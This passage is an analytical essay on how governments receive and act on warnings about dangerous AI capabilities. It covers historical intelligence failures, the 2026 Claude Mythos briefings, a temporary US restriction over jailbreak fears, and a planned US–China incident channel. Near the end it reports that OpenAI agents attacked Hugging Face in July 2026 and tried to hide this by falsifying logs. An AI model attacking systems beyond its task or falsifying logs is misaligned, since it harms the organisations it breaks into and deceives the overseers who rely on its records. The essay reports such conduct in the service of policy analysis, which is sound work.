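Betts found a drawback in each of the usual remedies. Analysts who always present the worst case raise so many false alarms that people stop listening. If an agency appoints someone to argue against the prevailing view, colleagues soon treat the objections as a ritual. Giving a leader several competing analyses lets her pick the one she already preferred. All three problems could affect Easterly's proposed council.

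He concluded that governments should try to fail less often but also prepare to survive the surprises they don't foresee. For water utilities, that means keeping a way to run the pumps by hand. Like Easterly's examples, his evidence comes mostly from famous failures, so it doesn't show how often warnings succeed.

### The Yom Kippur attack of 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Israel had received many signs that an attack was coming. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan secretly told Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syrian forces were in position for war. On 1 and 3 October a junior intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote that a large Egyptian exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass the papers on. Soviet advisers' families then began leaving both countries, and aerial photographs showed an exceptional build-up along the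 Suez Canal.

Military intelligence explained these signs away with a theory that Israelis later called "the Concept". According to this theory, Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not attack without Egypt. Events that spring seemed to confirm the theory. Egyptian forces had moved towards the canal, and the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, had ordered expensive preparations while the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, called war unlikely. No war came, so people trusted Zeira more in October. The spring alert may not have been a false alarm, since Egypt's president later said he had considered attacking in May and put it off.

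Before dawn on 6 October, a very well-placed Egyptian source warned Israel's leaders that war would start that day. They expected the attack at sunset, but it began at about two in the afternoon. That was roughly ten hours after the warning, and the army needed at least two days to mobilise the reservists on whom Israel's defence depended. Meir approved a large call-up that morning but refused to strike first because she feared losing American support. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

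By that morning Israel's leaders believed the warning, but they had ten hours for a response that took 48 hours. The water utilities would be in the same position if they learned of the break-in a week before the release. Israel's leaders had also waited for near certainty because full mobilisation was expensive. Much less evidence would have justified a partial call-up two days earlier.

The Concept could easily have an equivalent in AI. An official who is sure that no model can beat an active defender could dismiss every result from an undefended test network. The comparison is weak in other respects. Egypt was hiding its plans, while a developer that reports a dangerous model wants officials to believe it. The 1973 warning also concerned one attack on one day, while officials who receive a capability warning may never get a final message that settles the question.

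### The summer of 2001

George Tenet, the director of the CIA, later described the system as "blinking red" in the months before 11 September 2001, as Easterly recalls in the Oman Observer. Officials acted on some of the warnings, and because most of the reports pointed to an attack overseas, they closed embassies and moved warships out of port.

Domestic agencies did much less. The commission that investigated the attacks found that they never mobilised, because they had neither direction nor a plan. On 6 August the president's daily intelligence brief carried an item headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". The commission counted it as the 36th item that year about Osama bin Laden or al-Qaeda, and it gave no date and did not describe the plot. Some officials also doubted the warnings. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wondered whether bin Laden was only testing American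 reactions. The cabinet-level committee on national security did not meet to discuss al-Qaeda until 4 September.

The commission's finding suggests that a warning achieves little unless specific people already know what to do when they receive it. An ambassador overseas could close an embassy, but nobody had told the aviation regulator, the border service and the FBI what each should do at home if the danger rose. Water utilities could face the same problem in an AI emergency. If CISA tells them that AI models have gotten better at hacking, but not which software to disconnect, they may wait for someone else to act.

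Better-prepared agencies might still have failed to stop the attacks, because they might never have found the missing details. The case also involved a known enemy that had attacked Americans before, whereas a warning about AI capability may not identify an attacker.

### Claude Mythos: who knew what, and when

The most complete AI case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. On 29 March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company was privately warning top American officials that the unreleased model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, wrote on 10 April that these warnings had begun at least a month earlier, so by about 10 March. The earliest date supported by a report from the time is 29 March, so the intervals below start there. If Fortune is right, each is at least 19 days longer. Some information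 about the model was already public by 29 March, because Fortune had obtained an unpublished Anthropic post about it.

Anthropic told the newsletter Platformer, in *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that before the announcement it had briefed senior US officials, including CISA, on what the model could do in attack and defence. The company also gave the Commerce Department an early briefing. These accounts don't include the dates of the briefings or when the British government first heard. UK AISI had the model by April, when it published its test results.

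Anthropic's own testers had used the model to find thousands of serious software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. UK AISI then found that the model could take over a simulated company network.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after 29 March | Did the warning cause it? |
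|---|---|---|---|
| About 31 March | Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent question technology chiefs about AI and cyberattacks | 2 | Probably |
| 7 April | Bessent and the Federal Reserve's chair warn bank chiefs | 9 | Yes |
| 15 April | The Bank of England's governor names Mythos as a risk | 17 | Probably through the public announcement |
| 28 April | California's cybersecurity centre issues a bulletin | 30 | Probably through the public announcement |
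| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | 65 | In part |
| 12 June | The US restricts foreign access to two newer models | 75 | No, it had a separate trigger |
| 22 June | Five countries' cyber agencies issue a joint statement | 85 | Unclear |
| By 6 July | CISA is using Mythos to check government software | 99 | Yes, after a long delay |

### What the warning caused

The date in the first row comes from Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which cites a CNBC report that the call took place a week before the release. *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a Wall Street Journal report that SarkariForms reposted, describes a call in April at which Vance said the new models threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. It adds that a White House briefing had helped alarm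 him. The Reuters and Journal reports name some different participants, so there may have been two calls.

The bank meeting took place on the day of the announcement, which suggests that private notice had given the Treasury a head start. Many of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for another meeting, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). In a different week, the Treasury might have needed longer to gather them.

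Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey raised the risk in a speech eight days after the announcement, and the bank was arranging an emergency briefing for chief executives, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House* reports. Bailey named the model, so his speech is clearly linked to it, but he could have learned about it from the news.

CISA, which helps to defend water utilities, started using Mythos Preview months after some of the world's largest technology companies. Many of Anthropic's corporate partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. Two weeks after the launch, CISA had been briefed on the model but could not use it, although the NSA already did, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CISA had lost more than a third of its staff. Defense One (2026) reported in June, when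 CISA was getting access, that federal technology leaders had complained of poor guidance from the national cyber director's office on how to use the model. By early July, CISA was scanning government code for flaws that spies and criminals could use, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

Distrust of Anthropic probably contributed to the delay. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models without certain restrictions. When two senior officials met Anthropic's chief executive on 17 April, a critic inside the administration accused the company of using Mythos to "find friendly ears in the government" (Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026)). David Sacks said publicly that he did not consider Mythos an existential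 threat, as long as people used such tools to strengthen their defences. Either remark could have given a reluctant official a reason to wait.

One response may have delayed others. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had asked Anthropic not to extend access to more organisations that manage critical digital infrastructure. That lowered the risk of a leak, but it also kept a tool for finding flaws from some of those who most needed it.

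Calls and meetings took place within nine days, but the agency most directly responsible for civilian defence took more than three months to start using the model. Anthropic later wrote that the hard part was now checking, reporting and fixing the flaws that such models find, so earlier access might not have led to many more repairs. There is no public count of the systems that owners repaired because an official had warned them.

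The Mythos warning clearly influenced the June executive order, since the Journal reported that officials were weighing such an order as part of their response to the model. But other developers had similar models by then, and the administration might have acted on those alone.

### The June restriction and its reversal

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards for general use, alongside a more restricted model, Mythos 5. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Bessent to say that users might be able to jailbreak Anthropic's most powerful models, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The government acted the next day.

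On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no details of the security concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government has not published the directive.

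The administration and Anthropic disagree about what led to it. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and distributed the model anyway. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. About two weeks earlier, officials had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organisation had access to Mythos. The White House said the organisation had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn that access without needing the threat.

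The Commerce Department allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 in late June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Users regained access on 1 July. The restriction had lasted 18 days. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

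This was by far the most forceful action of the period, and it came about a day after its immediate trigger. The March warning contributed only indirectly, by making officials worry about this type of model. Jassy could reach the Treasury secretary by phone, and the Commerce Department already had a legal tool it could use immediately. That tool was designed for exports, but it also cut off American customers, including any who were using the models to find flaws in their own systems. The public never learned what evidence would have ended the restriction sooner.

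### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June the heads of the cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both cyber attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which the NSA published.

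They advised leaders to connect fewer systems to the internet, install security patches faster, deal with software that its makers no longer support, limit who can access critical systems, and rehearse their response to a break-in. They conceded in the statement that these steps "are not new", and they did not name a model or set a deadline.

A former intelligence officer writing in The Cipher Brief could not recall an earlier joint public warning from the five agencies, so he thought that issuing this one mattered as much as its words. He reads it as a specific warning that models capable of serious attacks would be widely available within months. The text is vaguer, and doesn't specify what a model will be able to do in six months that it cannot do now, or how the agencies would know.

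The statement came 76 days after the Mythos announcement and ten days after the restriction on foreign access. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* places it after the restriction, but the order alone doesn't show that the restriction led to the statement. The agencies may have been responding to Mythos, to several models or to classified intelligence.

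A statement signed by six senior officials gives a water utility's board good reason to pay for overdue repairs, but the utility's engineers would learn little from it because it doesn't identify which of their systems is most exposed.

### What a government could agree in advance

American officials improvised most of their response to Mythos. A government could instead decide beforehand what each level of alert requires and who may order it. For the water utilities, such a plan might look like this:

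| Alert level | What testers have found | What happens next | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | The model completes half the steps of the break-in | A second team repeats the test within two weeks | The head of the government's testing centre |
| Warning | The model breaks into the test system | CISA gets access within three days and alerts the software's maker | The director of CISA |
| Severe | A person with no hacking skill can use the model to break in, and no repair is ready | The developer delays general release for up to six weeks | A cabinet member, under a new law |
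| Emergency | Copies of the model are attacking real utilities | The developer shuts down or isolates the model | The president or a state governor, with a court review within days |

The lower two levels need little new authority if the developer cooperates. They would have changed the Mythos case most, because CISA would have had the model around 1 April if the warning level had applied from 29 March. The upper two levels need a law, because the June order relies on voluntary cooperation.

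California's proposed emergency shutdown power belongs at the top of this scale, and the June restriction strengthens the case for it. Officials who want to stop a model will use whatever power they have, and a power designed for that purpose can at least specify what evidence is required, how far the shutdown extends and how to appeal it. A developer that has rehearsed a partial shutdown could also block hackers without cutting off every hospital that uses the model. But California could not recall an open-weight model, and a shutdown would not repair the water systems.

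Barnett makes a broader case for preparing early. He lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Some responses also take years to prepare. A government that wants to halt large training runs has to know where the chips are, and it can't find them all within a week of an alert. Political obstacles may also grow as companies gain influence and people come to depend on their products.

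Barnett's argument supports preparing for a halt better than it supports automatic triggers. He believes governments can't tell when they are near the point of no return. If he is right, nobody can set the threshold for stopping in advance. His proposals include tracking chips, requiring developers to report capabilities, and opening talks with China. These would make a halt possible without committing anyone to one.

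The Trump administration has rejected a pause in AI development, mainly because it fears losing the lead to China. In May, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, raised a milder idea when he compared future oversight of advanced models to the approval of new drugs. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that opposes heavy regulation, told the Wall Street Journal that such oversight would upend the president's pro-growth policy. A country that promises to stop at a given threshold also tells its rivals when it will stop. If the threshold is too low, the country delays a harmless product and gains nothing.

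These objections give strong reason to reject an automatic shutdown but little reason to reject an automatic phone call. In the earlier example, where 30 per cent of alerts are right, automatically postponing the release would prevent $30 million of damage on average and waste $140 million. Automatically requesting the repair would prevent the same damage, if the repair works, and waste $700,000. The administration could accept automatic repair requests and still refuse any pause. It also restricted two models in June, which shows that it will stop a product when it judges the danger serious enough.

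Deciding in advance has drawbacks. Officials lose the freedom to act on what they learn later, such as that the developer's safeguards are better than expected. Analysts may also understate a finding because they know what response a "severe" rating would trigger. One remedy is to make the response both start and end automatically. For example, a release might be paused for three days and then go ahead unless a named official extends the delay and gives written reasons. This leaves room for the official's judgement but prevents the delay from continuing through inaction.

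### What crisis exercises have found

In a crisis exercise, participants play officials or company leaders responding to an invented emergency as it unfolds. CISA ran the US government's first such exercise on AI security in June 2024, at a Microsoft office in Virginia. More than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours on an attack involving an AI system. A second exercise that September, at Scale AI's San Francisco headquarters, simulated an incident in the financial sector. CISA used what it learned in a January 2025 guide to what companies and agencies should tell each other during such an incident. Sharing is voluntary, and the guide deals with attacks and software flaws more than with warnings about what a new model can do.

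In RAND's *Robot Insurgency* exercise, players acted as the president's senior national security advisers during a wave of deadly cyberattacks. They did not know at first whether a foreign state, criminals or AI systems outside anyone's control were responsible. Their choices depended heavily on the answer, since a government can threaten a state but not a runaway program. RAND's researchers recommended faster ways to identify the source of such an attack, more resilient infrastructure and plans agreed in advance. Hugging Face faced a small version of the same problem in July 2026.

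The game *Intelligence Rising* covers the period before a crisis. Players lead governments and AI companies through several years of fictional AI progress. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. They reported that races between players were destabilising, that company and national interests often clashed, and that avoiding catastrophe usually required cooperation between rivals.

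These findings fit the historical cases but are weak evidence about how real officials would behave. Players know that nobody will lose an election or a billion dollars, and the designers choose which dangers are real. Players also learn to act on every alarm if the scenario always ends in disaster. The exercises did not measure whether a plan agreed in advance makes a response faster or better. CISA could test that cheaply by giving the water-system report to 20 teams, with the report being a false alarm for half of them. Half the teams in each group would receive a response plan. CISA could compare how many hours teams with and without a plan took to alert the utilities, and how many of each delayed a harmless model.

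## Whether warnings can pass between countries

Utilities outside the United States may run the same control software as those in the water example. A hacker with the new model could attack a pumping station in Nairobi as easily as one in Ohio. But no international rule requires the American official who reads the developer's report on 1 April to tell anyone in Kenya.

Most countries are in Kenya's position. Stanford counted 59 notable AI models released by American developers in 2025 and one by British developers, according to Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. A government with no frontier developer on its territory has no company it can order to report. Its testers can't examine a model before release unless the company or another government lets them. The EU has partly avoided this because developers accept its reporting rules in order to sell in its market.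 Smaller countries have less to bargain with. Australia heard about the OpenAI agent in its Medicare portal twelve weeks after the event.

Few governments have a routine for sharing such news. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. It used only public information, so it would have missed private arrangements between allies. The Five Eyes cyber agencies, for example, work together closely enough to have issued their joint warning in June. Other countries are starting with nothing in place. In November 2026 Australia and China agreed to hold talks on AI safety, governance and applications, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*.

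### The US–China incident channel

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" while the Chinese government still calls it AI.

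Both governments used the word "incidents", which does not cover capability warnings. Under a literal reading of the agreement, American officials would use the channel if the water-system model got into a real Chinese utility, but not if it broke into a test copy in the developer's laboratory.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Sharing test methods would help each country find dangerous capabilities in its own models, but neither would learn from this what the other had found. China's public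 summary did not mention testing.

The governments have published very little about how the channel would work. The Greek technology site InfoCom points out that the White House did not say when it would start, which incidents count, or what information each side would share. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has said who would staff it or what a government should do after receiving an alert. Neither government has published a deadline for sending or answering an alert.

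Specialists expect different kinds of incident to trigger a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese platform instead of Hugging Face in July, Washington would have had to send an alert under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks that both countries' leaders should quickly hear about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

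### What happened in November

The Chinese negotiators ran short of time in September and left the details for November, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by an account linked to Chinese state television. The post lists what they hoped to settle: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, what to share, and what should happen if one side fails to report.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI systems make, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote only that the countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. It mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The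 reported results of the meeting included no rules for the incident channel.

It is unclear whether the separate AI talks took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed them for 27 November, but no other known report gives this date. In December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, said the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear. It added that Bessent and his counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the Shenzhen summit. They could still have met a week later. Until either government publishes a result, there is no good reason to think the channel works.

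The talks also depend on the two countries' trade relations. China's commerce ministry said in September that the first AI dialogue had taken place within the trade negotiations, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. This lets senior officials who already meet regularly discuss AI, but a tariff dispute could interrupt the dialogue. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and that Washington announced plans in late November for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods.

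### China's emergency system

China already treats AI as a possible source of national emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan, published in February 2025, listed AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that require "mass monitoring and prevention". At a Politburo session that April, Xi called on the country to "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes this speech and describes what has followed.

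Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases. Authorities first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then monitor for signs of one, then rescue people and limit the damage, and finally rebuild. In September 2025 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued guidelines that apply the same phases to generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and advise companies to automatically monitor users' prompts and the models' outputs.

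The guidelines deal mostly with services that people already use. Before release, a company whose public model could influence opinion must register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and pass a security assessment. To pass, the company must show, among other things, that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and is reliable. A model could meet those requirements without being tested on water systems.

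Zhang and colleagues want to close this gap by linking companies' safety frameworks to the emergency system. Regulators would require frontier developers to keep such a framework and test for catastrophic risks. In the prevention phase, a developer would announce its tests, its thresholds and the safeguards for each threshold. In the monitoring phase, it would run the tests at set intervals, and officials would treat the results as a continuing measure of danger. Zhang and colleagues compare this approach to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, and most emergency planning to fire escapes.

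In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a Chinese example of such a framework, with "yellow lines" and "red lines". If a Chinese model completed half the steps of the water-system break-in, it might reach a yellow line, and the developer would add safeguards and oversight. If it let a novice finish the attack, it might cross a red line, and the developer could have to stop the model's release. But the framework is voluntary, and companies don't always publish what they find. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without releasing the results.

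### Who could send a warning

A government has to be told of a danger before it can warn the other government. Triolo says both countries first need domestic rules that require the main AI companies to report serious incidents. Lee and Hedlin similarly say that leading companies in both countries do not supply the information the channel would need.

In the United States, a warning could start with a developer that chooses to brief officials, or with tests by the NSA or CAISI. Both agencies have technical staff, but neither can force a company to hand over an unreleased model.

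In China the problem is nearly the reverse. The government has great power over companies and has sent officials from the CAC and the state planning commission to AI laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. But Lee and Hedlin point out that China has no central body for AI safety. Responsibility is spread across the CAC, the planning commission, the industry and science ministries and other agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the best specialists work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models or logs.

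At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, called for mandatory incident reporting. He also said that the two countries should agree on what an AI accident is and which ones each must report, according to the Free Press Journal. Chinese rules already require some incident reports, so he presumably considers them too narrow. Reporting laws would not solve a problem that Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned of at the same event: a company may not know beforehand when its model will exceed the limits set for it.

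### How countries report outbreaks

The International Health Regulations show what a binding duty to warn other countries looks like. Nearly 200 states have accepted them, and the current version dates from 2005, after China had been slow to report the SARS outbreak. The process works as follows:

1. A doctor or laboratory notices unusual cases and tells the national health authority.
2. The authority assesses an urgent report within 48 hours by asking four questions. Is the effect on health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Could it spread abroad? Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?
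3. If the answer to any two is yes, the country notifies the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours, through an office that someone can reach at any time.
4. If the WHO hears of an outbreak from another source, such as a newspaper, it can ask the country to confirm it and expect a first reply within 24 hours.
5. The WHO informs other countries, in confidence if necessary. Its head may declare an international emergency and recommend measures.

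The questions would work well for AI. An official assessing the water-system model could answer yes to the first three in a few minutes, without deciding whether the model could "materially" help an attacker. A permanent contact office would also cost little to copy.

The first step is much harder to reproduce. A new virus makes people ill, and any competent laboratory with a sample can study it, but nobody outside the company can observe an unreleased model's hacking ability. The WHO also has the power to follow up newspaper reports. On 31 December 2019 it noticed an online statement about pneumonia cases in Wuhan, asked China for details the next day and received them on 3 January. A similar power would help with AI incidents that have a victim, but seldom with private test results, because they produce no public statement to follow up. Open-weight models are the exception, since any country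 can download and test one.

Reporting a threat can also harm the country that reports it. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other countries began to ban flights from southern Africa within days. If a government announced a dangerous AI capability, foreign governments might likewise ban the model, and its developer would probably lobby against any announcement. The WHO cannot fine a country that stays silent, and the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, left it in January 2026.

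### How rival states use a hotline

A hotline lets rivals explain an event before either treats it as an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct teletype link the following year. Operators staffed it day and night and sent test messages every hour.

On 8 June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, in the eastern Mediterranean. President Johnson sent aircraft to investigate and used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but not their purpose, so this was the fact most likely to prevent a mistake.

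Christopher LaRoche sees the same need in AI. He writes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him calling the planned channel "a step in the right direction".

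But Johnson knew where his own aircraft were going. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents finished attacking Hugging Face a week before OpenAI realised they were responsible. If the target had been a Chinese power company and Beijing had used the channel to ask Washington for an explanation, American officials could honestly have said only that they didn't know. That answer might still have helped if they had promised another message in six hours and begun phoning developers. The two sides would need to agree on a form for such a message, because otherwise an official with no explanation will be tempted to send nothing.

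The recipient would also have to believe the explanation. A state that had attacked deliberately could blame a runaway agent, and most of the evidence either way would be in the developer's logs. Sharing these might expose trade secrets, and even logs that the developer hasn't altered may be inaccurate. According to VOA, Reuters reported that the agents in the July attack had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

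A hotline is useful only if someone answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The two armed forces have held regular talks on safety at sea under a 1998 agreement. China suspended them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. They have continued twice a year since, and a separate military group on crisis communication met in Washington in early November 2026, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports. An AI channel could meet on fixed dates and bring together the people who handle incidents, as these groups do. It would be safer to keep it separate from the military and trade talks,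 so that a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs doesn't close it.

| Part of the older systems | Would it work for AI? |
|---|---|
| A contact point that answers at any hour | Yes, if each side names one and tests it |
| Fixed questions that decide when to notify | Yes, once both sides agree on definitions |
| Following up reports from outsiders | For incidents with a victim, but rarely for test results |
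| Independent checks of the evidence | For open-weight models; otherwise only with the developer's help |
| A government that knows what its own side did | Only after the developer has traced its agents |

### The secrecy dilemma

Telling a rival about a dangerous capability could help the rival build it too. Even a warning with no technical detail shows that the capability is achievable, which may persuade the rival to spend more on it. A warning may also reveal which systems are still open to attack. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is behind the United States in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

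In the water example, the loss is limited because the developer plans to release the model anyway. Suppose Washington tells Beijing on 20 April, and Chinese developers need six months to build an equivalent once they know it is possible. They would finish around 20 October instead of 1 December, shortening the US lead by six weeks, but Chinese utilities that use the same software would have just enough time to install the repair before 1 June. If the developer meant to keep the model for internal use, Beijing might have learned nothing for a year without the warning, so the warning would shorten the lead by much more.

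Researchers can also reveal secret work by stopping publication. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. AI analysts likewise watch for companies that suddenly stop publishing. A government that discovers a hidden capability this way may assume that its rival wants it as a weapon, and may speed up its own programme or prepare for an attack that nobody intends.

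How much a warning gives away depends on what is in it. The utilities need to know what to repair, while a rival's developers would rather know what the model can do and, most of all, how the company built it. In its encryption guidance, the NSA told operators what to replace without saying what was broken, and a foreign utility could use similar advice just as well. Chan suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. But even repair advice can help an attacker if it reaches a hostile government before utilities elsewhere have acted on it. For software flaws, it may be safest for the software's maker to send the repair to all its customers at once.

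Governments have a much stronger case for telling a rival about an incident than about a new capability. The victim of an incident can already see that something has happened, so an explanation gives away little and could prevent retaliation. A capability warning gives away more, and the rival may have no suspicion to correct. Governments therefore have good reason to start with incidents, as the United States and China have done. A broader agreement also looks unlikely for now. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump said at the November summit that the United States would oppose any "globalist" regulation of AI.

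The argument about copying hardly applies to countries like Kenya, which have no frontier developer that could act on the news. Their governments could receive capability warnings with little harm to America's lead, although each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. A US–China channel helps these countries only if one of the two governments passes the warning on.
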